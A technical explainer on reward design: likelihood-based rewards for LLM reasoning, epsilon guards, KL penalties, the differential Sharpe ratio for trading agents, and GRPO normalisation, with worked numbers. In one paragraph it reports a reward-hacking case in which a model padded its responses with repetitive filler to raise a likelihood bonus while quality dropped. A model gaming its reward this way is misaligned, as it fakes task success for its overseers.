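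The probability of the right answer is often very close to zero, as a classifier's output can be in adversarial imitation learning. Some researchers use the probability itself as the reward and others use its logarithm, and the two choices have opposite problems.

### Four rewards from the same probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives each possible next token a probability based on everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compare four rewards built from these numbers:

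- the probability of the whole answer, used by a 2025 method called VeriFree
- the mean of the token probabilities, used by Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*
- the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' logarithms
- the log-probability per token, which is that sum divided by the number of tokens

Yu and colleagues give an example with two sets of token probabilities for a three-token answer. The sets differ only in the first token.

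| Token probabilities | Probability | Mean | Log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.537 | −5.07 | −1.69 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0315 | 0.550 | −3.46 | −1.15 |

The probability of the answer rises fivefold from the first row to the second, while the mean hardly changes.

The probability reward is the model's chance of writing exactly the reference answer after its reasoning. On average, it therefore equals a binary reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. It is less noisy than the binary reward because computing it doesn't require sampling an answer.

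### Opposite faults near zero

If better reasoning doubles the probability of the reference answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the probability reward rises by 0.4. If it doubles the probability from 0.000001 to 0.000002, the reward rises by only a millionth, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The log-probability rises by 0.69 in both cases. A small change in the probability p equals p times the change in log p, so at p = 0.001 the probability reward gives a thousandth of the log reward's signal.

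Long answers have tiny probabilities. In one of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests, an untrained model gave proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 per token. A 300-token proof at that rate has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Float32 can't represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the product of the token probabilities would round to zero after about 80 tokens, and its logarithm would be minus infinity. Adding the tokens' log-probabilities instead gives −387 and needs no guard.

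The log-probability is a flawed reward because it has no lower limit. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.1 after three of them and 10⁻¹² after the fourth. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' learning algorithm subtracts from each attempt's reward the average reward of the other three. With the log-probability as the reward, the result is −25 for the fourth attempt and +8.4 for each of the others. With the probability as the reward, the results are −0.1 and +0.03. Raising the probability after one of the three ordinary attempts from 0.1 to 0.2 would add only 0.69 to its log reward, which is small next to the effect of the one bad attempt.

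Comparing attempts with each other also makes the logarithm less dangerous. If all four attempts at a hard question have log-probabilities near −387, the common part cancels and only the differences remain. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also limit the overall size of each update to the model's weights, which limits the effect of an extreme reward.

### Which model is better

Taking the logarithm of the probability can change which of two models has the higher average reward. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 to the reference answers to two questions, while another assigns 0.4 to both. The first model has the higher average probability (0.45 versus 0.40), but the second has the higher average log-probability (about -0.92 versus -3.51, using natural logarithms).

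| Probabilities | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.45 | −3.51 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The uneven model gets more right answers on average, but the even model gets a higher log reward. The uneven model gives the right answer to the easy question a probability of 0.9, so it would have to give the right answer to the hard question at least 0.178 to have the higher mean log-probability. Its mean probability would be higher even if it gave that answer a probability of zero.

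If reasoning could be optimised separately for each question, the probability and log-probability rewards would favour the same reasoning, because the logarithm always rises with the probability. The rewards differ when improving the answer to one question makes another worse, or when the model can't tell which answer is right. Suppose the answer to a type of question is A in 60 percent of cases and B in the rest, and no reasoning can separate the cases. The average probability reward is highest, at 0.6, if the model always answers A, while the average log reward is highest if the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4.

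A program can take the model's most likely answer (greedy decoding) or pick an answer at random according to the model's probabilities (sampling). In the example, greedy decoding picks A after either kind of training and is right 60 percent of the time. Sampling is right 60 percent of the time after training on the probability, but 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time after training on its logarithm.

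A variant called JEPO averages the probability of the right answer over several attempts at the same question, then takes the logarithm. If two attempts give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the reward is log 0.45 = −0.80, which is higher than the −0.92 for two attempts at 0.4. One bad attempt therefore doesn't make the reward very negative if another attempt at the same question succeeds. JEPO still adds logarithms across questions, so it penalises a model that fails one question completely.

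### Results with short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, each with about 3 billion parameters. They used two datasets of maths problems with short answers, MATH and DeepScaleR, and two datasets with long answers, Alpaca (instruction following) and NuminaProof (proofs). For the short-answer datasets, they ran each method with two random seeds and 32 attempts per question. The binary reward gave 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 otherwise.

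The table shows the results for Llama on MATH. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. The supervised model learned to predict the reference answers without writing any reasoning.

| | Greedy success (%) | Sampled success (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Binary reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
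| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Supervised | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

The results follow the pattern in the example with A and B. All the rewards lead to about the same success with greedy decoding, but log training lowers success by almost 7 points when answers are sampled. The drop is larger for Llama on DeepScaleR, where sampled success is 18.0 percent with the log-probability reward and 28.5 percent with either the probability or the binary reward. The log-trained model gives some probability to several plausible answers, while the others are often confidently wrong.

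The log reward gives lower perplexity than the probability reward, which is unsurprising because perplexity is almost exactly what the log reward measures. Part of the gap comes from scoring each answer after a single piece of reasoning. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the probability over 32 pieces of reasoning before taking the logarithm, the results corresponded to perplexities of about 2.0 for the log reward and 3.7 for the probability reward.

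They write that all the likelihood rewards beat the binary reward in greedy success with 32 attempts per question. But with Qwen on DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward reached 37.9 percent and the binary reward 38.3, a difference smaller than the variation between the binary runs. So for short answers, the choice of reward matters little if the program always takes the most likely answer.

### Results with long proofs

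No program checked the long answers, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted the reference texts. They used four attempts per question. The table shows the results for Llama on NuminaProof.

| | Perplexity | Length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
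| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| Supervised | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected for probabilities around 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Training on the log-probability matched supervised training, but only while the written reasoning almost disappeared. The lengths include formatting tokens, which account for the supervised model's 5 tokens, so the log-trained model kept about four tokens of actual reasoning and had in effect become a supervised model.

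The logarithm's steepness near zero probably doesn't explain why the reasoning got shorter, because rewarding the mean token probability, which always lies between 0 and 1, also cut it to 9 tokens. On Alpaca, where the probability reward did change the models, it also shortened their reasoning, from 134 to 59 tokens for Llama and from 84 to 17 for Qwen. The probability reward preserved the reasoning on proofs because it had almost no effect there.

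Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that shorter reasoning made the reference answers easier to predict at the start of training. To check, they had the untrained model generate 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 proof problems. Across all the problems, longer reasoning went with slightly higher log-probabilities for the reference answer. But among attempts at the same problem, which are the only ones the learning algorithm compares, longer reasoning went with lower log-probabilities. The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after its own reasoning.

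On the maths problems with short answers, the reasoning also got shorter at first under the log reward but then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible reasons why it didn't recover on proofs. Long reasoning may take longer to train, because the algorithm has to work out which of several hundred tokens helped. Alternatively, a model that writes a long answer may do its reasoning internally while writing, so separate reasoning adds little. They tested neither explanation directly.

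They tried three remedies:

- A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the reasoning longer but made the predictions worse.
- A penalty for every token below a minimum length, which they set between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same effect.
- Before the main training, they taught the model to predict answers that followed its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the predictions only matched supervised training.

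According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, JEPO eventually beat supervised training on long answers when its developers used about ten times as much training, larger batches and a lower learning rate. The failure on proofs may therefore be due to too little compute. Having people grade the models' proofs would be useful, because a low perplexity on one reference proof doesn't show that a model can write a valid proof.

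### Averaging the token probabilities

Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because one unlikely token, such as an unexpected synonym, can make the product very small. Long answers are more likely to contain such a token. They note that VeriFree avoids the problem by discarding questions whose reference answers exceed seven tokens, which leaves less varied training data.

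When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product in their system, the score fell from 55.4 to 33.5 on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, and from 56.5 to 34.2 on Minerva, a maths benchmark. The untrained model scored higher on both, at 41.4 and 37.6. This is strong evidence against the product on data with longer answers. They didn't include the log-probability in this comparison.

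The mean has a different weakness. Suppose a ten-token answer consists of nine routine tokens and one decisive number.

| Token probabilities | Probability | Mean | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 nine times, 0.01 for the number | 0.009 | 0.892 | −4.70 |
| 0.85 ten times | 0.197 | 0.850 | −1.63 |

The mean gives a higher score to the reasoning that gets the number wrong, while the product and its logarithm are higher for the other reasoning, which is more than twenty times as likely to produce the whole answer.

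This weakness did little damage in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments. Rewarding the mean token probability gave a perplexity within 0.01 of the log-probability's on Llama's proofs, and a higher sampled success rate on MATH. They conclude that the log-probability is the only reward that works well everywhere, but the mean comes close enough that I expect the choice to depend on whether perplexity matters.

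Yu and colleagues also subtract the reference answer's mean token probability without any reasoning, and set negative results to zero. If that baseline is 0.6, attempts that score 0.59 and 0.1 both get zero, so the model can't learn that one was much worse. When a learning algorithm compares only attempts at the same question, subtracting a baseline alone has no effect because it shifts every score equally, but setting negative results to zero does change the comparison. Without both operations, the scores on the two benchmarks were 2.7 and 2.4 points lower, so the lost signal doesn't seem to have hurt much.

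### Later results from 2026

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, compared the log-probability with a binary reward on the same training data. With greedy decoding, both averaged 31.5 percent on seven maths and science benchmarks. This agrees with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding that the two rewards are about equal in greedy success on maths. On four general benchmarks, the log-probability did better, at 36.4 percent against 34.6.

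In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward each reasoning step by the amount it raises the reference answer's log-probability per token above the previous best. If the value starts at −3 and is −5, −2 and −1 after the first, second and third steps, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The rewards always add up to the best value minus the starting value. Rewarding every increase would give 4, and the model could gain by repeatedly lowering the log-probability and raising it again, as with the cube reward that limits losses.

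A rise in log-probability from −10 to −5 would still earn a reward of 5, far more than a correctness reward of 1. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale the two rewards separately before combining them. Their full method beat training on correctness and format rewards alone on all eight datasets, but each result comes from a single run, and the method also trains the model on its own correct solutions.

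A probability reward can lose its signal even when the probabilities aren't small. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that as reasoning gets longer, attempts ending in right and wrong answers receive increasingly similar rewards. They argue mathematically, under assumptions about how predictable long texts become, that the ratio of two such probabilities approaches 1. The difference between their logarithms then approaches 0, so switching to log-probabilities wouldn't restore the signal.

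Their remedy includes a penalty on the longer attempts at a question, which applies only if all the attempts are unusually long and their rewards are unusually close. For example, if two such attempts earn rewards of 0.80 after 1,500 tokens and 0.83 after 2,000, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from the longer one's reward, which leaves the shorter one with the higher reward. With this penalty and a rule that skips many of the questions on which the model is most uncertain, the average score over seven benchmarks was 58.0, compared with 56.2 for Yu and colleagues' method. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was 2.7 points lower, possibly because such questions need long reasoning.

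Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, let the model write its own answer and then measure the probability of the reference answer given the model's answer. This probability is higher when the two answers agree, so the reward acts as a soft check of correctness.

All of these rewards score a reference text that the model can't alter. Rewarding the probability of the model's own text is riskier. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a test that added such a bonus, based on the average log-probability per token under the original model. That average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but a quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the average. For example, 485 ordinary tokens at −1.50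 followed by about 1,200 tokens of filler at −0.35 would average −0.68. An upper limit on the bonus didn't prevent this.

### A floor under the probability

An obvious way to keep the logarithm finite near zero is an epsilon guard, either log(p + ε) or log(max(p, ε)), where p is the probability of the reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't test one, but its effect can be calculated. The table shows how much each reward rises when p doubles, with ε = 0.001.

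| Probability before doubling | log p | log(p + ε) | log(max(p, ε)) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.000001 |

When p is far below ε, log(p + ε) is approximately log ε + p/ε. This behaves like the probability reward multiplied by a constant, so the signal vanishes again. With log max(p, ε), it vanishes completely. On a 300-token proof, any floor that float32 can represent would give every attempt the same reward.

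The floor also removes the penalty for getting worse at a hard question if the right answer's probability is already below the floor. Suppose a change in the model raises the probability of one question's right answer from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers another's from 0.0009 to 10⁻⁹. The log-probabilities change by +0.18 and −13.7, so the plain log reward falls. With a floor of 0.001, the reward rises, because the second answer is scored as if its probability were 0.001 both before and after the change.

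But a small floor doesn't reverse the earlier choice between 0.9 and 0.001 and two probabilities of 0.4. To reverse it, ε would have to exceed 0.178 in the max version, or 1.57 as an added constant. Applying the floor to each token instead of the whole answer preserves more of the signal. With a floor of 0.0001, each token contributes at least −9.2, and the model can still learn from every token above the floor.

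Ranking the attempts is another way to limit the reward without losing the signal for tiny probabilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes NOVER, a method that ranks attempts by perplexity. Ranks are bounded and still distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁸ from one of 10⁻¹⁶⁰, but a trivial improvement counts as much as a large one. The paper's formula also divides the log-probability by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning. If the answer's log-probability is −2 per token, the adjusted perplexity is 7.4 after one token of reasoning and 1.4 after a hundred, so longer reasoning can rank higher without improving the prediction.

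### Log ratios between two models

Training often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training. Yang and colleagues give the common formula for each token:

penalty = ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = reference model's probability / trained model's probability

The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It grows slowly as the reference model's probability for a token approaches zero. When that probability is 0.000001 and the trained model's is 0.5, the penalty is 12.1. If only the trained model's probability is tiny, the penalty is very large because it divides by that probability.

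Suppose there are only two possible tokens.

| Token | Trained model | Reference model | ρ | Penalty | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 493 | 0.49 |
| Common | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The average penalty is 0.69, but the penalty is 0.19 on almost every token and 493 on one in a thousand. If the rare token's probability fell to a millionth, its penalty would be about 500,000, but it would still add only 0.5 to the average. As that probability falls, the average stays finite while the estimate becomes more erratic. The plain log ratio, log(trained/reference), has the same average and avoids the extreme values caused by the division. It is −6.2 for the rare token and 0.69 for the common one. However, it can be negative for single tokens, and it is noisier when the two models are nearly the same.

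The program also adds up the penalty over all tokens, so changes in behaviour that affect fewer tokens tend to incur a smaller penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards agreement with the majority answer among several attempts. If each changed token adds 0.2 to the penalty, changing 400 reasoning tokens adds 80, while changing only 5 answer tokens adds 1. The training therefore favours settling on one answer without changing the reasoning.

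Learning algorithms use a second ratio, between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. Yu and colleagues clip this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.27. The standard formula multiplies the attempt's score by both the clipped and unclipped ratios and takes the smaller product, so the clip doesn't limit high ratios when the score is negative. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the ratio is 50, and the formula gives 1.27 for an attempt with a score of +1 but −50 for one with a score of −1.

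Piao and Park use a log ratio to decide which reasoning tokens deserve more credit. They compare a token's probability when the model has seen the right answer with its probability under the reference model, which hasn't seen it. The ratio can be very large when the reference model gives the token almost no probability. They rescale the log ratios within each piece of reasoning, clip them and convert them to weights between −1 and 1. The weights can strengthen or weaken an attempt's score for a token but can't reverse its sign. With the weighting strength set to 0.5, a score of 0.2 becomes a value between 0.1 and 0.3. Piao and Park report that training can become unstable without these controls.

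The same kind of ratio can train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student writes the text, and each token earns

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 10⁻⁹, the reward is −19.5. The optimal student matches the teacher and writes that token once in a billion times. Putting a floor of 0.001 under the teacher's probability raises the reward to −5.7, but the optimal student then writes the token about once in a thousand times, or roughly once per thousand-token text. Clipping the log ratio at −5 instead avoids this when the teacher gives nearly all its probability to one other token, because the unwanted token still gets a lower reward than the other token until the student's probability for the unwanted token has fallen to the teacher's level.

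## Dividing a reward by its own spread: trading and language-model training

A designer can also divide a reward by its standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their mean. The standard deviation approaches zero when the results are nearly identical, whether they are good or bad. Trading agents often train on such a ratio, computed over many days, and a popular method for training language models divides by the spread of the rewards for several answers to the same question.

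### The Sharpe ratio as a daily reward

A trading agent decides each day how to divide its money between investments. Finance calls the percentage it makes or loses a return, but this isn't the return that a learning algorithm maximises, so "gain" is the clearer word. (A loss is a negative gain.) The Sharpe ratio compares the gains with their risk:

Sharpe ratio = mean gain / standard deviation of the gains

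A strategy with a mean daily gain of 0.1 percent and a spread of 1 percent has a gain-to-spread ratio of 0.1. Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, chose this ratio as their objective because the designer doesn't have to specify a minimum gain or a maximum risk.

The ratio describes a whole period, but an agent needs a reward at every step. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998), therefore keep two running averages, A for the gain R and B for its square:

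A ← A + η × (R − A)

B ← B + η × (R² − B)

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then B − A², and the running Sharpe ratio is S = A/√(B − A²). The constant η controls how quickly old days fade. Sood and colleagues use 1/252, since a year has about 252 trading days. The reward, called the differential Sharpe ratio, is

D = (B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

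where A and B are the values from before the day's gain. For small η, the day changes the running ratio S by about η × D. D is therefore a change reward, and without a discount, the rewards in an episode add up to roughly the improvement in S divided by η.

Moody and Saffell trained systems this way to trade the S&P 500 share index on monthly data. Over 25 test years, trading on the systems' combined vote gave an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the shares. Systems trained with Q-learning reached 0.63, but they used a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The formula is still in use, for example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025).

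### A variance smaller than the rounding error

Suppose every daily gain is close to 1 percent, with a spread of 0.0001 percent. As fractions, these are 0.01 and 0.000001, so

- A² is 0.0001
- B is 0.000100000001
- B − A² is 0.000000000001, or 10⁻¹²

Near 0.0001, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 7.3 × 10⁻¹² apart, which is seven times the true variance. The subtraction can only return a multiple of that spacing, so this is an extreme case of catastrophic cancellation.

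| B − A² | Spread | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² (correct) | 0.0001% | 10,000 |
| 7.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00027% | 3,700 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite |
| −7.3 × 10⁻¹² | NaN | NaN |

An unstable formula can give a negative variance, even though a true variance is never negative, and the square root of a negative number gives NaN. The web page *Online (one-pass) algorithms* describes a program that crashed on real data for this reason. Schubert and Gertz (2018), in *Numerically Stable Parallel Computation of (Co-)Variance*, found the same formula in widely used software, including the database PostgreSQL and the data-processing system Apache Spark.

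Ordinary shares don't cause this problem. With a mean daily gain of 0.05 percent and a spread of 1 percent, A² is 0.00000025 and B is about 0.0001, so subtracting A² from B loses hardly any precision. In float32, the errors become noticeable when the spread is below about a thousandth of the mean.

The repair is a method that B. P. Welford published in 1962. It adds up squared deviations from the current mean, so it never subtracts one large square from another. Finch (2009), in *Incremental calculation of weighted mean and variance*, extends this approach to running averages like A and B. With V for the variance, the update is

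δ = R − A

A ← A + η × δ

V ← (1 − η) × (V + η × δ²)

In exact arithmetic V equals B − A², so the optimal policy stays the same. V can't become negative, because the update only adds and multiplies nonnegative numbers. In the example, δ is around 0.000001 and float32 stores gains near 0.01 to within a billionth, so V is accurate to within a few percent.

Welford's method can't restore digits that the gains have already lost. If the program calculates each gain from two share prices stored in float32, the gain can be wrong by almost a ten-millionth, which is nearly a tenth of the spread in this example.

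A misprint can also produce a negative variance. *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) derives the differential Sharpe ratio, but its update for B uses R instead of R². In code that followed this line, B would approach A, so the computed variance would approach A − A². A mean gain of 0.05 percent would then give a spread of 2.2 percent, however much the gains actually varied, and a mean loss of 0.05 percent would give NaN.

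### Quiet starts and sudden gains

Sood and colleagues start with A = B = 0, so the formula gives 0/0 on the first day unless the program treats that day separately. As long as the agent holds only cash that earns no interest, every gain is zero, so A and B stay at zero and the formula still gives 0/0.

The next few rewards can be enormous. Suppose the agent gains 0.01 percent on the first day and 1 percent on the second. With η at 1/252, the program's estimate of the spread after one day is 0.0006 percent, and the reward for the second day is about −78,000, even though the agent made money that day.

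To see why, let z be the number of spreads by which the day's gain exceeds the average, so z = (R − A)/√V. The formula for D then simplifies to

D = z + ½ × S × (1 − z²)

This version is exact, and it needs only the square root of V, not the cube of that root. The z² part penalises any unusual day, even an unusually good one, because both raise the measured risk. D is highest at z = 1/S. For an agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, S is about 0.063 per day, so the reward starts to fall only when a gain exceeds the average by more than about 16 spreads. For an agent with S = 10, it starts to fall when a gain exceeds the average by more than a tenth of a spread.

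An agent that earns 0.01 percent a day with a spread of 0.001 percent has S = 10. If it gains 1 percent one day, z is 990 and D is −4.9 million. The running Sharpe ratio falls from 10 to 0.22, but the estimated fall, η × D, is about 19,000. The formula is valid only when one day makes little difference, which is not the case when the spread is tiny.

Rewarding the actual change in S would give −9.8 for that day. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also replaces the approximation with a method that maximises the exact Sharpe ratio. Its agents did significantly better in the training years than agents rewarded with the differential ratio. According to the paper, consistently better results in other years can be expected only if overfitting can be solved, so the more accurate reward hasn't yet been shown to produce a better trader.

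Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, use an epsilon guard that replaces the variance with max(variance, ε). This removes zero and negative values. Since the program then takes a square root, the smallest possible spread is √ε. With ε = 0.00000001, the program treats every daily spread below 0.01 percent as 0.01 percent. The reward for the 1 percent gain would then be about −4,800, which is still far larger in magnitude than an ordinary day's reward.

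Their printed formula also leaves out a part of the reward:

D = z − ½ × S × z²

The missing ½ × S depends only on earlier days, so it doesn't affect which of today's gains is best. But if gains keep the same mean and spread, z averages 0 and z² averages 1. The full formula then averages zero, while the shorter one averages about −½ × S. An agent that maintains a high Sharpe ratio therefore loses more reward per day than one with a low ratio. At an annual ratio of 1, the loss is about 0.03 per day, so it may not matter much in practice.

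*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* also tests a reward that divides by a running measure of losses alone. Gains then don't count as risk, but the denominator is zero until the agent's first loss.

### A tiny gain with almost no risk

Even with exact arithmetic and a spread that is never zero, the Sharpe ratio can favour a strategy that earns very little. Suppose one strategy gains an average of 0.01 percent a day with a spread of 0.001 percent, and another gains an average of 1 percent a day with a spread of 2 percent. Over 100 days, the first earns about 1 percent, while the second typically more than doubles the money. But the first has a Sharpe ratio of 10, and the second has a ratio of 0.5.

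The table shows what happens when the designer adds a guard to the spread.

| Guard added to the spread | Quiet | Bold | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0.50 | quiet |
| 0.001% | 5.0 | 0.50 | quiet |
| 0.01% | 0.91 | 0.50 | quiet |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.48 | bold |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.33 | bold |

The quiet strategy scores higher than the bold one unless the guard exceeds about 0.019 percent. A guard that large is more than a numerical safeguard, because it changes what the agent maximises.

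The guard, which was meant to prevent division by zero, also gives the agent a reason to borrow and invest more. Without a guard, putting half the money in cash halves both the mean gain and the spread, so the ratio stays the same. With a guard of 1 percent, and ignoring interest, the bold strategy scores 0.25 with half the money invested, 0.33 with all of it and 0.40 with twice as much, half of it borrowed.

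A better fix for this example is to subtract the interest on cash from every gain before computing the ratio, as the standard definition requires. If cash earns 0.009 percent a day, the quiet strategy's ratio falls from 10 to 1, while the bold strategy's stays at about 0.50. If cash earns 0.01 percent, the quiet strategy's ratio is zero. Sood and colleagues approximate the interest rate as 0 percent. That was reasonable for the recent history they had in mind, but it makes any cash-like investment look excellent when rates are higher.

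### Subtracting the variance instead

Another reformulation is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean gain:

score = mean gain − λ × variance

This has no singular state. With λ = 10, the quiet strategy scores 0.01 percent and the bold one 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percent, so the bold strategy is better. With λ = 50, the bold strategy scores −1 percent and the quiet one is better. The ranking switches at λ = 25, so the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a choice Sood and colleagues wanted to avoid.

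The program can use R − λ × (R − A)² as the daily reward. With λ = 10, the agent that unexpectedly gained 1 percent receives +0.009, compared with −4.9 million under the differential Sharpe ratio. This reward still penalises gains, but only those more than 5 percentage points above the average.

The division can return through the optimal policy, however. If an agent invests k times its own money, its mean gain grows by k and its variance by k², so the best k is

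k = mean gain / (2 × λ × variance)

With λ = 10, this is 1.25 for the bold strategy and 50,000 for the quiet one. At the best k, the score is the square of the Sharpe ratio divided by 4λ, so an agent that can borrow without limit or interest again prefers the strategy with the higher Sharpe ratio. A limit on borrowing prevents this. For example, if k can't exceed 1, the bold strategy scores higher at λ = 10.

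Dinkelbach's method would remove the division but keep the same objective, so it would still choose the quiet strategy.

### Scoring answers against each other in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training language models to reason, rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question, as Kevin's training did with kernels. The reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the score of each answer as

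score = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The algorithm makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Subtracting the mean makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, but dividing by the standard deviation changes what the model learns.

If one answer in eight is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The right answer scores 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong one scores −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. The table includes the overall strength of the update, which is the group's average score when only right answers count.

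| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Score if right | Score if wrong | Strength with division | Strength without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the strength with division is exactly the group's standard deviation. Without division, it is the standard deviation squared.

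Dividing by the spread makes almost decided questions count more than they otherwise would, but an evenly split question still counts most. When only one answer in a group is right, that answer scores 2.65, but the average size of the scores in the group is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group, and the overall update is weaker too. The statement in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that the formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided" is therefore true of the rare answer, but not of the group as a whole.

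### What ε does in a group

With right-or-wrong rewards and eight answers, the standard deviation is either zero or at least 0.331. A small ε therefore matters only when all the answers are right or all are wrong. It then turns 0/0 into 0, so the group has no effect on the model. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more questions to replace them.

With continuous rewards, such as kernel speed-ups or the probability of a reference answer, the standard deviation can take any value. Suppose a group has two answers whose rewards differ by 0.000001. Each reward is 0.0000005 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.0000005.

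| ε | Scores |
|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | +0.98 and −0.98 |
| 0.000001 | +0.33 and −0.33 |
| 0.0001 | +0.005 and −0.005 |

With the smallest ε, the model learns as much from this difference as it would from that between a right answer and a wrong one. The difference might be only rounding error. Float32 numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so two rewards near 10 that differ only in the last binary digit would get scores of almost +1 and −1.

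Even identical rewards can get nonzero scores. If a program adds eight rewards of 0.1 one after another in float32 and divides by eight, rounding error makes the computed mean 0.000000007 higher than each reward. If the program also uses this mean to compute the standard deviation, all eight answers score −0.43 with ε = 0.00000001, so training makes all of them less likely. With ε = 0.0001, they score −0.00007, which is harmless.

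The guard should therefore be well above the rounding error and any measurement noise, but below the smallest difference worth learning from. A value of 0.0001 suits rewards between 0 and 1. If reward differences of a few millionths matter, the designer should rescale the rewards first.

### Why the division changes the objective

Without the division, training maximises the success probability p, averaged over the questions. To see what the division does, suppose the groups are very large and ε is negligible. The mean of a group's rewards is then p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A small change in the model that would have been worth dp is now worth

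dp/√(p(1 − p))

The function of p with this slope is 2 × arcsin(√p), because

- the slope of arcsin(u) is 1/√(1 − u²)
- with u = √p, that is 1/√(1 − p)
- the slope of √p is 1/(2√p)
- multiplying the two slopes by 2 gives 1/√(p(1 − p))

So GRPO maximises the average of 2 × arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p. Davis and Recht derive the same result. They also show that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives something close to log(p/(1 − p)), which is even steeper near 0 and 1.

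Raising a question's success rate from 1 to 11 percent adds 0.48 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 45 to 55 percent adds only 0.20. Each change adds 0.1 to the plain objective. Going from 89 to 99 percent also adds 0.48 to the arcsine objective, so it gives extra weight to easy questions as well as hard ones.

This can change which of two models is better.

| Success rates on two questions | Mean of p | Mean of 2 × arcsin(√p) |
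|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.45 | 1.28 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.37 |
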